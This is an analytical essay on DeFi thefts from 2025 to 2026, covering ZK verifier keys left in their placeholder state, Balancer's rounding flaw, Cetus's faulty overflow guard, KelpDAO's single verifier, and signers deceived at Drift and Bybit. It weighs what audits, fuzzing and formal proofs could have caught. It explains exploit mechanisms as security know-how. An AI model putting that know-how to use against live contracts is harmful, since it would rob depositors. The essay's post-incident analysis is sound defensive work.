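Veil Cash and FOOMCASH, which both lost money in February 2026, used zero-knowledge proofs. To withdraw, a user submits a short cryptographic proof that the withdrawal matches an earlier deposit, without revealing which one. A verifier contract checks this proof against a verification key, which is a fixed set of numbers. The pool relies on soundness for protection, which means that nobody can get the verifier to accept a proof of something false, such as a deposit that never took place.

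Both protocols used the Groth16 proof system, which is sound only if the developers generate its key properly. They do this in a two-phase setup, in which participants contribute secret random numbers and then destroy them. The first phase can serve many applications, but each application needs its own second phase. Until somebody contributes to the second phase, the widely used tool snarkjs sets two of the key's values to the same placeholder, but the system is sound only if those values are independent. Neither team completed the second phase, so the deployed verifiers still contained the placeholders and accepted proofs from people who had never made the corresponding deposits.

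zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* describes these as the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge systems. The firm had expected the first one to involve a subtle error in the mathematics. Comparing the deployed code with its source would not have helped, because a verifier of this kind normally has the key written into its source, so the wrong numbers would have matched.

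Veil Cash lost 2.9 ether and recovered all of it. Rekt News' *Default Settings* reports that Pashov Audit Group had audited the protocol, but that the verifier contract was outside the audit's scope. Veil Cash was a modified copy of Tornado Cash, an older service. Developers who copy a well-tested protocol get its code, but they still have to do the setup themselves.

FOOMCASH, a lottery, had no public audit. Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* values the funds taken at $2.26 million, while zkSecurity puts the figure closer to $1.5 million. A security firm took most of the money to keep it from thieves and returned $1.84 million. A researcher took the rest in response to FOOMCASH's public challenge, whose terms included "THE ONLY RULE IS CODE". The team then asked for 90% of the researcher's share back, but the researcher kept about $320,000.

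zkSecurity's staff admit that their first thought was that this could have happened to one of their own clients, since deployment is often outside the scope of their audits and clients often don't share the details. The firm says it will now insist on reviewing deployment code and scripts.

Auditors seem to be paying more attention to setup. Beyer finds that faults in initialization and upgrades rose from about 4% of published audit findings in 2022 to about 11% in 2025, and links the rise to the spread of upgradeable proxies. But a review that ends before deployment cannot cover a value that someone enters at deployment.

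### Checks that would have exposed the faults, and their cost

In each of these cases, a check requiring no unusual skill would have revealed the fault before the theft.

| Case | Check | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Euler | List every function that can change a balance and confirm that each one calls the health check | One rule, which software can apply to every new version |
| Vyper | Have one locked function call another with the same lock, and confirm that the call fails | One short test of the compiled program |
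| Nomad | Send an unproven message to a copy of the live contract, and confirm that the contract refuses it | A test that loads the live settings and knows the message format |
| Veil Cash, FOOMCASH | Confirm that two values in the deployed key differ | A comparison of two published numbers |

People who have studied the Euler theft disagree about whether software could have caught it. Verma argues in *Euler Finance Exploit Analysis* that faults in economic incentives "cannot be caught by static analyzers or automated tooling". Stephens reports that a custom rule for Veridise's static analysis tool flags only donateToReserves in the relevant contract. The rule requires every function that can modify a balance to reach the health check. Verma and Stephens can both be right, because the rule finds the missing check but cannot work out that anyone would profit from its absence, which is Verma's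 point. Veridise sells the tool, and Stephens wrote up the result after the theft, when it was clear which rule to write. The result therefore shows that the check is feasible, but not that a reviewer in 2022 would have thought of it.

Fuzzing depends less on knowing where to look, because the developer supplies only the solvency invariant. anajuliabit's test checks that invariant for Euler and fails because of the donation function, donateToReserves. But the developer still has to include every function in the search. A test suite written before eIP-14 would not have called donateToReserves unless somebody had added it.

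A unit test (a small automated test of one piece of behavior) could have caught the compiler bug behind the Curve thefts, according to Chen, who disagrees with those who called for formal verification of the compiler afterward. The test that the Vyper team added in version 0.3.1 supports Chen's point, as it consists of two short functions. Any project that used the compiler could have run a similar test on its own contracts without knowing how the compiler assigns storage. The Vyper team has still set out plans for formal verification and a written specification of the language. These would also cover faults that nobody has thought to test for, but they would take much more work. The compiler had no bug bounty at the time of the thefts, according to CertiK, even though many protocols depended on it.

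The FTC alleges that Nomad mostly tested "happy-path" cases, in which valid messages go through, and seldom checked that invalid ones fail. A test of invalid messages was clearly missing, but it might have missed the flaw unless it used the live settings. If the developers had run it on a fresh copy of the contract with an ordinary root as the starting value, zero would not have been on the approved list. The contract would have refused the unproven message, and the test would have passed.

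Stephens therefore recommends running a fuzzer against a snapshot of the deployed contracts. Veridise sells a fuzzer that can do this, and Stephens says it finds Nomad's fault with the first properly formatted message. CertiK's *Nomad Bridge Exploit Incident Analysis* likewise suggests that a broader review, including the deployment process, could have caught the fault, and CertiK sells such reviews. Both companies have a commercial interest in what they recommend, but anyone can check the reasoning by repeating the experiment on the public record.

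The verification key is the easiest part to check. After the FOOMCASH incident, zkSecurity asked the analysis firm Dedaub to scan many blockchains for keys with the same flaw. The scan found a few contracts, none holding significant funds. Searching whole blockchains required specialist tools, but any user of Veil Cash could have compared the two numbers in its key.

The FTC alleges that Nomad could have prevented or limited its failures through "readily available and relatively low-cost measures". This seems fair for any single measure, but the total cost rises because nobody knows in advance which one will matter, and because the checks have to be repeated after each change. Euler's founder says it had already paid for more audits than is usual. Reviewing every upgrade against the entire protocol also takes more of the auditors' time and delays repairs, which is a drawback when the flaw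 is serious. Euler's original flaw was minor, so the team could have waited for a full review.

Automated checks are the best value for this comparison, because an expert's review has to be paid for again each time. Once a developer has written an invariant, software can check it on every commit and, with somewhat more work, against the live contracts.

The alternative was far more expensive for Euler, even though its users recovered their money. The company spent eighteen months building a new protocol, which it says went through "tens of independent security audits". When the protocol launched in September 2024, Euler found that the market still did not trust the brand.

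The timing of checks matters as well as their number. The order that the FTC (2025) proposed in December would require Nomad to run a security program and have an independent assessor examine it every two years. Nomad's faulty code was live for about six weeks before the theft, so an assessment on that schedule would most likely have taken place before the code was deployed or after the theft.

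## Testing whether the verified property is strong enough

A correct proof about the exact code that runs does not protect users if its model omits the faulty part of the program, or if the proven property is so weak that it still holds after users have lost their money. So after matching the reviewed code to the live program, a reader has to ask which losses could still happen even if the proof is correct.

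The theft from the exchange Balancer v2 on 3 November 2025 is well suited to this question because three firms that had reviewed Balancer's code, one of them with proof software, published accounts of what they had checked. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) reported that day that one security firm had counted about $128 million in losses. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) put the total at over $125 million, including thefts from copies of Balancer that other teams ran. About $45 million had reportedly been recovered by February, according to BlockSec's *#3 Balancer V2 Incident* (2026).

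### The rounding fault

The thieves mainly robbed composable stable pools. These hold assets that should trade one for one or at a known exchange rate, such as ether and a token representing staked ether (ether locked up to help run the network). In a composable pool, users can also trade shares of the pool itself, called pool tokens.

Contracts store amounts as whole numbers of a token's smallest unit, which varies in size. Many tokens have 18 decimal places, while most stablecoins have six. Before calculating a price, a Balancer pool multiplied each amount by a scaling factor to give them all the same precision. If the factor only adjusts for decimal places, the result is a whole number. Otherwise the result may include a fraction, which the contract has to round off, and Balancer's code always rounded down.

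A pool should round exchanges in its own favor. When a trader asks to receive a fixed amount, the pool should round that amount up before calculating what the trader owes. If it rounds down, it charges for less than it hands over. Balancer's developers knew that the direction mattered, but they rounded everything the same way because they expected the effect to be minimal. They explained this in a comment beside the function, reproduced in Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), and added that "there's no rounding error unless `_scalingFactor()` is overriden". Overriding a function means replacing it with a new version in a contract that builds on the original.

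The developers soon overrode the scaling function three times in 2021, according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), who analyzed the theft for OpenZeppelin. On 16 July the developers gave one type of pool a new scaling function that also multiplied by the token's exchange rate. They made the same change for linear pools on 1 September and, on 20 September, for the pool type they later renamed the composable stable pool. The comment accurately stated an assumption that the developers then broke in other contracts without changing the rounding. Brener and colleagues also quote a version of the comment that lacks the condition, so anyone who read only that version would have learned only that the effect was minimal.

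In their example the scaling factor is about 1.058. The table applies it to three amounts, measured in smallest units.

| Amount | Exact product | Stored value | Share of the product lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 50 | 52.91 | 52 | 1.7% |
| 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

The error is always smaller than one unit, which is negligible in a normal trade. Seventeen units of ether are worth less than a billionth of a cent. But Balancer v2 let users make a batch of trades and settle their debts only at the end, and a pool's balances could fall to almost nothing during the batch. The contract priced pool tokens by dividing the pool's calculated value by the number of tokens outstanding. In a nearly empty pool, undercharging by one unit lowered that value noticeably, which made the pool tokens too cheap.

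BlockSec, which does not appear on Balancer's list of auditors, traced the theft to the rounding and notes that Balancer's preliminary report confirmed this. Halborn, another security firm, mentioned rounding only as a preliminary step. It blamed poor access control in a function for managing account balances, which supposedly let the attacker withdraw other people's money by naming an account that matched the caller's own. This is hard to follow, since a check that the two match should restrict callers to their own accounts. Halborn's explanation implies that the missing property was that only an account's owner can withdraw from it, but proving that property would not have protected the depositors in these pools.

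### Who had examined what

Balancer publishes its audit reports with a warning that they do not guarantee correctness and that some contracts changed after their audits. Four firms worked on version 2, each with a different scope. The table covers the reviews most relevant to the fault. It combines Balancer's list with accounts from OpenZeppelin and Certora, and with Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem*.

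| Review | Code examined | Bearing on the fault |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February–March 2021 | The Vault (the contract that handles batches of trades), weighted pools, original stable pools | No pool in scope overrode the scaling function |
| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | The same parts | Fault not yet present, but fuzzing found similar rounding problems |
| OpenZeppelin, August–September 2021 | Changes to the original stable pools and their math library | New pool types out of scope |
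| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear pools and, on Balancer's list, the forerunner of the composable stable pools | Reported a rounding problem of "undetermined severity" |
| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | Composable stable pools | Math library out of scope |
| Certora, June–September 2022 | Composable stable pools | Proved two solvency properties, with the math simplified |

All three firms sell reviews, and each was explaining why its own work had not prevented the theft. Brener and colleagues write that the vulnerable code was added after OpenZeppelin's audit. This is true of the composable stable pools, where developers overrode the function ten days after the second audit ended. But by Brener and colleagues' own dates, developers had overridden it in one pool type before that audit began and in another during it. OpenZeppelin's better defense is that those contracts were outside its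 scope, which nobody seems to dispute.

Trail of Bits came closest to preventing the theft. In October 2021 it reported a problem with how the linear pools used the stable-pool math library, and it now says that the thieves exploited the same vulnerability. At the time, its reviewers could not tell whether anyone could profit from the problem in the linear pools as configured. They recommended extensive fuzzing to confirm that every calculation rounded in the intended direction. Trail of Bits describes this as a review of linear pools, but Balancer also lists the "Stable Phantom Pool", an earlier name for the composable stable pool. If the list is right, the review covered an early version of the vulnerable pool type.

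BlockSec locates the faulty rounding in the pool code that prepares amounts before passing them to the math library. The library's exclusion in 2022 would not by itself have hidden that line from a reviewer, but it would have removed the calculation needed to see how much damage the rounding could do.

Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022) reported that its software had proved the code "correct with respect to the formal rules" that the Balancer and Certora teams had written. Two researchers also read the code, and the software found some bugs along the way. The scope lists three files "and their various components". BlockSec found the faulty rounding in a file that isn't one of the three, although it may count as a component because the composable pool builds on it. The result is carefully worded, but a depositor can learn very little from it without seeing the rules.

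### What the proof allowed

Certora has since summarized the two main properties. The supply property was that users' balances of pool tokens never add up to more than the total supply. The minting property was that nobody can create new pool tokens without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

Suppose a pool holds assets worth 100 and has issued 100 pool tokens. The rounding fault lets a trader pay too little, and the assets fall to 99. The users' token balances still add up to 100, so the supply property holds. Nobody has created any pool tokens, so the minting property holds too. Both properties would still hold if the assets fell to zero and the depositors' tokens became worthless.

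Certora writes that the properties ensured that users' balances "always reflected actual underlying assets held by the pool", but the properties as summarized did not ensure this. The minting property restricts how tokens are created and does not stop assets from leaving the pool. It also may not cover every way of acquiring pool tokens, because a composable pool creates a huge stock of them at the start, which users can then obtain through ordinary swaps without minting.

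Certora names two further properties that it says would have caught the fault. The round-trip property is that swapping one token for another and back never yields more than the original amount. The share-value property is that no user operation reduces the value of a single pool token. In the example above, the first bad trade lowers the share value from 1 to 0.99, which violates the share-value property.

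One property is stronger than another if it rules out everything the other does and something more. The share-value property requires that a user's operation never lowers A/S, where A is the pool's assets and S is the supply of pool tokens. If S rises, A must therefore rise at least in proportion, so the minting property also holds. The minting property does not imply the share-value property, because it allows the operation in the example, where A fell while S stayed the same.

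Mutation testing, which Trail of Bits recommends for test suites, can also find such weaknesses in a proof. A tool makes small deliberate changes to the code, and if every test still passes, the suite doesn't check the behavior that changed. Similarly, if a proved property still holds after a change, the proof provides no evidence about the changed behavior. The supply and minting properties, for example, hold whether a pool rounds up or down, so proving them doesn't show which way it rounds.

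A stronger property alone would not have been enough, because the model was also incomplete. Stable pools use a formula that the contract solves by repeated approximation, which is difficult for proof software to handle. Certora's team therefore replaced the math library's functions with simpler descriptions of what they do. This abstraction made the proofs manageable, but Certora acknowledges that it can hide small rounding errors that build up. A team could have stated the round-trip property correctly and still proved it only for a model with exact arithmetic.

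### Whether anyone could have known

The right property is easy to name after a theft. Certora claims that its two new properties would have caught the fault, but it does not report running them on the 2022 code. Stephens's similar claim about Euler's missing check is better supported because it came with a result. Certora's claim also combines the separate questions of whether anyone would have thought of the properties, whether the software could have checked them, and whether the team would have taken the result seriously.

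Someone could have thought of the share-value property without knowing about the fault. It is close to what a depositor would ask for, which is that other people's trades should not reduce the value of the depositor's share. Anyone who compared that request with the supply and minting properties could have noticed that an empty pool satisfied both of those properties. Developers now treat the share-value property as a standard example. When the blockchain project Sui introduced proof software for its own contracts, it listed "this vault's share price can never decrease" among the things a developer can prove.

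People working on Balancer had also been thinking about rounding for some time. In an audit of earlier Balancer contracts, OpenZeppelin reported that "Rounding errors are not always in favor of the pool" and rated the issue low severity. Trail of Bits included a guide to rounding direction in its first report of 2021. The developers' comment identified exactly when the rounding would become inexact, so that case was an obvious candidate for a test or a rule.

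Trail of Bits responds that few people in the industry regarded arithmetic errors as a serious threat in 2021, when the largest thefts came from stolen keys, faulty access control and compromised websites. This reasonably explains why rounding got little attention, and the firm did report the problem anyway. It does not explain why the properties remained unproved later. In August 2023 an outsider earned $1 million for reporting a closely related fault in Balancer's linear pools, according to Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review*. The danger was clearly more than theoretical after that, and a team can add a rule to an old proof at any time.

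It is harder to say whether the software could have checked the stronger properties. The best evidence is that Certora proved a round-trip rule for Balancer v3, the next version. The real v3 contracts were too complex, so Certora used simplified pools. It says the rule would catch bugs of this kind but doesn't rule out every exploit. Certora could probably have checked a similar rule for v2, because the faulty rounding happened before the difficult formula. A model with a much simpler formula could still have exposed the error, as long as it kept the scaling step intact.

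The team might also have dismissed a correct warning. The software would have reported that the pool could lose less than one unit in a trade, and Trail of Bits points out that a loss of that size may not look significant when a tool first finds it. The team might then have relaxed the rule to let each trade lose up to one unit, which would allow a thousand trades to lose a thousand units. Even one unit is a large share of a pool that holds only a few dozen. Trail of Bits had found the problem in 2021 but could not show that it was dangerous.

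Reviews of a copy of Balancer v2 offer a partial test of what later, informed reviewers would have noticed. The blockchain project Berachain adapted the code for its exchange, BEX, which 0xIcingdeath, Xiaoming90 and colleagues examined for the audit network Spearbit in September and October 2024. Their *Bera Bex Security Review* (2024) lists eight earlier faults in Balancer and attributes two of them to incorrect rounding. For one of these two, it gives the remedy as "V5 enforces strict invariant", without stating which invariant. It advises Berachain to document every known fault and its remedy, but none of the reviewers' own findings was rated above low risk. In December, Nethermind's *NM-0362-BERACHAIN-BEX* (2024) reported a single informational point. Eleven months later, the attack on Balancer also affected Berachain, where, according to CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*, a friendly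 bot operator intercepted about $12 million and promised to return it.

These reviewers knew about earlier rounding faults in Balancer and still did not find the remaining one, which is evidence that awareness alone would not have been enough. It is weaker evidence about the stronger properties, because neither report describes a proof. The reviewers may also have spent most of their time on other code. Seven of the ten findings in the Spearbit report concern a fee collector and a helper contract for creating pools, and Nethermind used manual analysis and test cases on a fixed list of files.

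Certora's hindsight claim is fair for the share-value property. A careful team could have written that property in 2022 by starting from what depositors were owed. It is much less certain that the team would have kept the scaling step in the model or acted on a reported loss of one unit.

### Cetus: a guard with the wrong limit

At Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain, the developers identified the right property and wrote a guard to enforce it, but the guard used the wrong limit. An attacker took about $223 million on 22 May 2025, according to The Block's *Sui DEX Cetus says overlooked flaw in open-source library used by smart*. The computers that run the network then froze about $162 million of the money by refusing the attacker's transactions.

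People who supply tokens to Cetus choose how large a position they want, and the contract calculates what they have to pay. Dedaub's *The Cetus AMM $200M Hack* (2025) explains that this calculation failed at a step where the contract shifts a 256-bit number 64 places to the left, which multiplies it by 2⁶⁴. Sui's programming language, Move, halts the program if an addition or multiplication produces too large a result, but a left shift drops any bits that no longer fit without halting. Cetus therefore relied on a library function, checked_shlw, which was supposed to reject any number of 2¹⁹² or more.

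The mistake is easier to see in a system that stores four decimal digits and shifts numbers left by one place. Shifting 1,002 gives 10,020, but only the last four digits fit, so the stored result is 20. A correct guard would reject every number from 1,000 upward. The equivalent of Cetus's guard rejected only numbers above 9,000, so it let 1,002 through and the calculation continued with 20.

The real function set the limit at 2²⁵⁶ − 2¹⁹² instead of 2¹⁹², so the guard caught only about one in 18 quintillion of the numbers it should have refused. The contract could therefore calculate a price of almost nothing for an enormous position.

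In early 2023 the audit firm OtterSec found that the shift in an earlier version of Cetus's exchange, on the Aptos blockchain, could lose digits, and recommended replacing it with a checked shift. According to Dedaub, this solved the problem. A couple of months later the team moved the code to Sui, which handles 256-bit numbers differently, and the rewritten guard was wrong. OtterSec and another firm, MoveBit, audited the Sui version and missed the error.

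Zellic, a third firm, reviewed the protocol from 12 March to 8 April 2025, finishing about six weeks before the theft. Its report, *CetusProtocol* (Lee and Hwang, 2025), lists three informational findings and nothing more serious. Dedaub suggests that the library may have been outside the scope of these audits, or that reviewers took its arithmetic for granted because Sui supports such large numbers natively. Both explanations are plausible. A reader may also see "checked" in a function's name and assume that someone has already done the checking.

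In its incident report, Cetus attributes the theft to an incorrect overflow check in an open-source library. It also corrected a rumor that a previous audit had flagged the fault. The Block reports that Cetus said the auditors' warning concerned a different arithmetic check. The team admitted that it had wrongly taken several audits and the library's wide use among developers as sufficient protection.

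Here too, proving a weak property would have been falsely reassuring. A developer could have used the software to prove that checked_shlw never halts the program, because the faulty shift does not cause a halt. The useful property is that whenever the function reports success, its result equals the input multiplied by 2⁶⁴. This property fails for the input 2¹⁹².

Cetus's fault would have been much easier to find than Balancer's, and this judgment relies less on hindsight. The property follows from the function's purpose, and the obvious inputs to try are those on either side of the limit. Random testing would almost certainly have found the fault on the first attempt, because nearly all 256-bit numbers are above 2¹⁹². The fuzzer would have to call the function directly, though, since one that makes ordinary deposits through the exchange might never produce a large enough number. OpenZeppelin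 similarly notes, in the documentation for its own math library, that the bug "was not in novel math".

### Faults that proof software has caught

Proof software has also found faults before anyone exploited them. Most of the published examples come from Certora, which sells the software and has an incentive to publicize its successes. Certora reports that in March 2025 it found a subtle rounding problem, the same general kind of fault as Balancer's, in Kamino, a lending protocol on the Solana blockchain. It lists Kamino among the protocols for which it now proves that rounding always favors the protocol.

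In June 2025, Certora reported that formal verification had exposed a significant fault in how the protocol infiniFi handled redemptions, and said the engineers had corrected it. Some outside evidence indicates that Certora found real problems in this code. The security platform Cantina ran a public bug-finding contest on infiniFi and excluded certain known issues, including one it credited to Certora, in which users' rewards could shrink permanently. But that issue may not be the redemption fault, and Cantina's entry does not show whether the verification software or a human reviewer found it.

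The exchange Uniswap v4 is a more informative example because Certora compared two methods on the same property. Uniswap's developers had written a fuzz test to check that the amount a trader receives in a swap matches the amount specified. The test passed, but when Certora turned it into a rule for its proof software, the rule failed. The software considered a case in which the router, a contract that passes trades along, held some of the blockchain's own currency before the test began. The router then sent its whole balance to the trader, who received more than the specified amount.

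The fuzz test had the right property but had not covered every starting state. The proof software also checked routers that already held money, because nobody had specified that the router must start empty. This is an advantage over fuzzing, but it also produces alarms about states that could never occur in practice, so someone has to decide whether a router would ever hold money of its own. Certora says the faults it found by converting Uniswap's fuzz tests were subtle and particularly involved malicious hooks, which are outside contracts that a pool's creator can attach to the pool.

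Certora (2025) also reports that formal verification found a medium-severity fault in Uniswap v4. The fault broke an invariant about ticks, the small steps into which the exchange divides the range of prices. This report is more useful evidence than a general claim of success because it includes the property, the method and the severity.

These examples show that proof software can find faults that other methods missed, but they don't support Certora's broadest claims about it. When it announced its work on Uniswap v4, Certora (2025) wrote, "Instead of merely identifying bugs, we prove they cannot exist." That can be true only of bugs that would break a proven rule, in code that the model describes accurately. About nine months later, Certora's account of the Balancer theft included the more cautious lesson that "Solvency proofs are not sufficient."

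Its formal reports had been more careful all along. Certora's *Balancer V3* states, in nearly the same words as the 2022 report, that the contracts were correct with respect to the formal rules its team had written. That work covered several versions of the code, up to 4 September 2024. In December, Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) listed 21 issues in the same protocol, including three high-severity ones that could each have let somebody drain the Vault. The code was changing during Certora's review, so the developers may have introduced these faults afterward, or the faults may already have been present in code that satisfied every rule. To find out which, a depositor would need the rules and the exact versions of the code, to check whether any rule prohibited an unauthorized withdrawal from the Vault.

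## Checking assumptions about people, keys and outside data

Balancer and Cetus lost money through faults in their code. In the two largest DeFi thefts of the first half of 2026, from KelpDAO and Drift, the contracts did what their developers intended. The KelpDAO thieves gave its bridge false information, and the Drift thieves used genuine approvals that they had obtained by deceit. Proofs about these contracts would have assumed that the information was true and that the approvals were honestly obtained.

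Even a reader who is satisfied with the proven property therefore has to list what the code takes for granted and ask who checked each item. The assumptions that failed in this section's cases fall into four groups:

- Key holders know what they are approving, and nobody else can use their keys.
- The screens on which they read a transaction show what they will sign.
- Verifiers, the outside services that tell a contract what happened elsewhere, work independently of one another.
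- Prices reflect a real market, in which somebody would actually pay them.

A contract alone cannot test assumptions about people, keys or outside data. For example, it can count the signatures on a transaction, but it cannot detect whether someone tricked the signers.

### KelpDAO's single verifier

KelpDAO, or Kelp, issues rsETH, a token that represents ether users have deposited to earn staking rewards. By April 2026, people could hold rsETH on more than 20 blockchains, according to Rekt's *KelpDao*. Under the bridge's lock-and-mint design, an Ethereum contract called the adapter held the locked rsETH, and the other chains issued matching copies. *rsETH Incident Report (April 20, 2026)* (2026), by service providers for Aave, a lending protocol that accepted rsETH as collateral, states the guarantee as an invariant: the rsETH in the adapter must always equal or exceed the total of all the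 copies.

The adapter could not see the other chains, so it relied on LayerZero, a protocol that carries messages between blockchains. According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), each application chooses its own verifiers, which LayerZero calls decentralized verifier networks. A verifier runs servers that look up an event on the source chain and sign a statement that it happened. If an application requires two verifiers, LayerZero's contracts reject any message that only one has signed, so a thief has to corrupt both. LayerZero credits this design with "eliminating a single point of failure associated with early bridge designs".

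Kelp's route from the Unichain blockchain to Ethereum required one verifier, run by LayerZero Labs, and had no optional ones. This setup reintroduced a single point of failure.

Rekt reports that two of the verifier's three signers had to agree. But all three got their information about Unichain from the same pool of RPC nodes, servers that provide data about a blockchain's state. LayerZero writes that the signing service "assumed its RPC layer was honest". In March, attackers whom LayerZero's investigators link to North Korea tricked a LayerZero developer into installing malware. They used the developer's access to tamper with two of the company's own nodes, and on 18 April they knocked the outside provider offline, leaving the signers with only false data.

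The signers attested to a transfer that had never happened, and the adapter released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, leaving a balance of 223. The attackers never stole the signing keys, and the contract correctly confirmed that the signatures were genuine. Anyone with accurate data from Unichain could have seen that the message was false, because by Rekt's figures only 49.26 rsETH existed there, too little for anyone to have sent back 116,500. The contract on Ethereum checked only that the message matched the one the verifier had signed.

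LayerZero's monitoring also relied on the assumption that it received the same data as the verifier, but the tampered nodes sent false answers only to the verifier and correct ones to the monitoring tools.

### Who was responsible for the setting

The day after the theft, LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp for choosing a single verifier although LayerZero and others had recommended several. It added that the protocol "functioned exactly as intended". This is true of the contracts, which enforced Kelp's setting, but it leaves out the verifier, which LayerZero Labs also ran and which had signed a false statement.

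Kelp answered that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default. CoinDesk's *Kelp claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* (2026) describes a memo in which Kelp says LayerZero staff reviewed its configuration in eight discussions over two and a half years without warning of a serious risk. The memo includes a screenshot of a LayerZero employee writing "No problem on using defaults either". CoinDesk could not authenticate the screenshot, and even if genuine, it would support Kelp's claim only if "defaults" meant a single verifier.

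LayerZero told CoinDesk that Kelp had started with several verifiers and "manually downgraded". It also said that its single-verifier templates point to a dummy verifier, which rejects every message until the developer replaces it. The second claim fits poorly with CoinDesk's finding that LayerZero's quickstart guide and example configuration named LayerZero Labs as the only required verifier. Unchained's *Kelp DAO claims LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million* reports that the independent researcher banteg also found single-verifier defaults but could not prove which setting Kelp had first deployed.

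Kelp also argued that its choice was ordinary. yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack* cites public data showing that about 47% of LayerZero's 2,665 active applications used one verifier and another 45% used two. This suggests LayerZero's advice was not reaching its customers. It is weaker evidence about normal practice for a bridge holding hundreds of millions of dollars, because many of these applications were tiny. Rekt cites a separate count in which only 28 of 1,111 single-verifier applications had moved more than $100,000.

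LayerZero changed its position on 8 May. It apologized for its communication and said it had been a mistake to let its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, admitting, "We didn't police what our DVN was securing" (LayerZero, 2026). The full report ten days later repeated that Kelp had reduced the number of verifiers from two to one, but did not date the change. Its table of failures lists one for each side. Kelp's application had no second verifier to disagree, and LayerZero's verifier had no adequate protection against false data. This division seems fair, since the theft needed both failures.

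LayerZero's full report also corrects the impression its first statement gave of the company's own security. In April, the company said its "least-privilege principles", which give staff only the access they need, had limited the attack. In May, it reported as an improvement that developers' credentials "no longer hold administrator-equivalent access" to the nodes.

### What earlier reviewers had seen

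At least one reviewer had noticed Kelp's dependence on LayerZero's verifier. In early 2025, while Aave was considering whether to accept rsETH on two more blockchains, Arbitrum and Base, one of its technical advisers posted an analysis. The *rsETH (Arbitrum and Base) technical analysis* notes under "Miscellaneous aspects" that Kelp was using LayerZero's verifier and suggests adding others. Whatever Kelp had used at first, it apparently relied on one verifier for those routes more than a year before the theft.

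The adviser's original text mentions no risk and concludes that there is "no major blocker" to accepting the token. Rekt, which identifies the adviser as BGD Labs, nevertheless describes it as an explicit warning about the risks of a single verifier that others then disregarded. Aave's members voted in favor, according to the discussion below ACI's *Onboard rsETH to Arbitrum and Base V3 Instances* (2025). The adviser had found the right assumption but had not told the voters what would happen if it failed.

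LlamaRisk's later review, *Onboard rsETH to Aave V3 Avalanche Instance* (2025), did not mention the setting. It concluded that the bridge posed "little additional architectural risk" because Aave already accepted other tokens built on the same LayerZero standard. But each application chooses its own verifiers, so experience with those tokens could not show how many verifiers Kelp used.

LlamaRisk also listed five audits and a LayerZero bug bounty worth up to $15.5 million. According to CoinDesk, the bounty excluded harm from an application's own misconfiguration, including its choice of verifiers. Security researcher Sujith Somraaj says LayerZero had rejected a report of the same attack pattern because the attack needed every verifier to be corrupt. LayerZero confirmed that single-verifier settings were out of scope. Otherwise, it argued, anyone could create an application, appoint themselves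 its only verifier and claim a reward for cheating it. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the bounty offered no assurance about the part of Kelp's bridge that failed.

None of these reviews reported who could change the setting. The technical analysis lists the adapter's administrator as a multisig that needed three of six signatures. LayerZero's full report says that a different account, called the delegate, sets the verifiers, and that Kelp's delegate was an ordinary account with a single key. LlamaRisk lists the same address among the six multisig signers, so one signer could apparently have changed the number of verifiers alone. This played no known part in the theft, but a reader who saw "three of six" would have thought the setting was better protected than it was.

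### Genuine approvals for a theft

Drift is a derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain. A group called the Security Council held Drift's administrative powers through a multisig that required two of five signatures. On 1 April 2026, thieves took over those powers and removed about $285 million. QuillAudits' *Drift Protocol $285M Multisig Exploit (Explained)* (2026) reports that the thieves had tricked two of the signers into approving transactions in advance.

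An ordinary Solana transaction expires soon after it is signed. Drift's signers had used a durable nonce, which keeps a signed transaction valid until it is submitted. BlockSec explains that the thieves could therefore hold the approvals and use them whenever they chose. The multisig's rule relied on signers understanding a transaction and still wanting it when it took effect, and neither was true at Drift, although both signatures were real.

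Rekt's *Wrong Attack Surface* recounts that Neodyme, auditing Drift in 2024, noticed that an administrator could add a new market without the contract checking where its prices came from. Neodyme rated this as informational, since only the administrator could do it. Thieves later took over the administrator's account and used this power to make a worthless token count as valuable collateral. The rating was reasonable if the administrator was honest, but far too low if the account was stolen. Auditors could report a rating for each case, which would show users how much depends on the keys.

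In February 2025, thieves stole roughly $1.4 billion from Bybit, a conventional exchange that kept ether in a multisig wallet. They first attacked Safe{Wallet}, the software Bybit's staff used to approve transfers. The signers' screens showed what looked like a routine transfer, but the transaction they signed gave away control of the wallet. More signers would not have helped much if all of them had read the same false screen.

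Resolv, which issues a stablecoin, lost $24.5 million ten days before the Drift theft. Rekt traces the loss to a breach in the supply chain of outside software. The thieves used the breach to get cloud credentials, and used those to get a key that could approve minting tokens. Four Pillars' *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* points out that Resolv had no multisig, so one key was enough. Rekt does not report whether Resolv's auditors had warned about this. If they had, the team's response would matter more than the limits of the audit.

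| Case | Guarantee | Unstated assumption | What reviewers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| KelpDAO | Locked rsETH covers every copy on other chains | The one verifier reads true data | Audits covered the contracts; LayerZero's bounty excluded the choice of verifiers |
| Drift | Only the Security Council can change markets and limits | Signers know what they approve and when it will take effect | Neodyme examined the code and trusted the administrator |
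| Bybit | The wallet pays out only with enough signatures | The screen shows the transaction that the staff sign | A review of the wallet contract does not cover the website that displays transactions |
| Resolv | New tokens need a signature from an authorized key | Only Resolv can use the key | Rekt names no review of how Resolv stored the key |

### Prices after the backing has gone

The thieves who robbed Kelp deposited 89,567 of the stolen rsETH at Aave as collateral and borrowed other tokens worth about $193 million. They did not try to sell most of the rsETH, which would have driven down its price. Aave's contracts accepted the deposits because the rsETH was genuine and its reported price had not changed.

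That price came largely from Kelp's exchange rate, the amount of ether each rsETH represented in Kelp's accounts. LlamaRisk had recommended this source in January 2025. Such a rate is hard to manipulate through a burst of trading in a thin market. But it could not reflect the loss until Kelp updated its accounts, and Aave's service providers warned that the old price might persist for some time after the theft.

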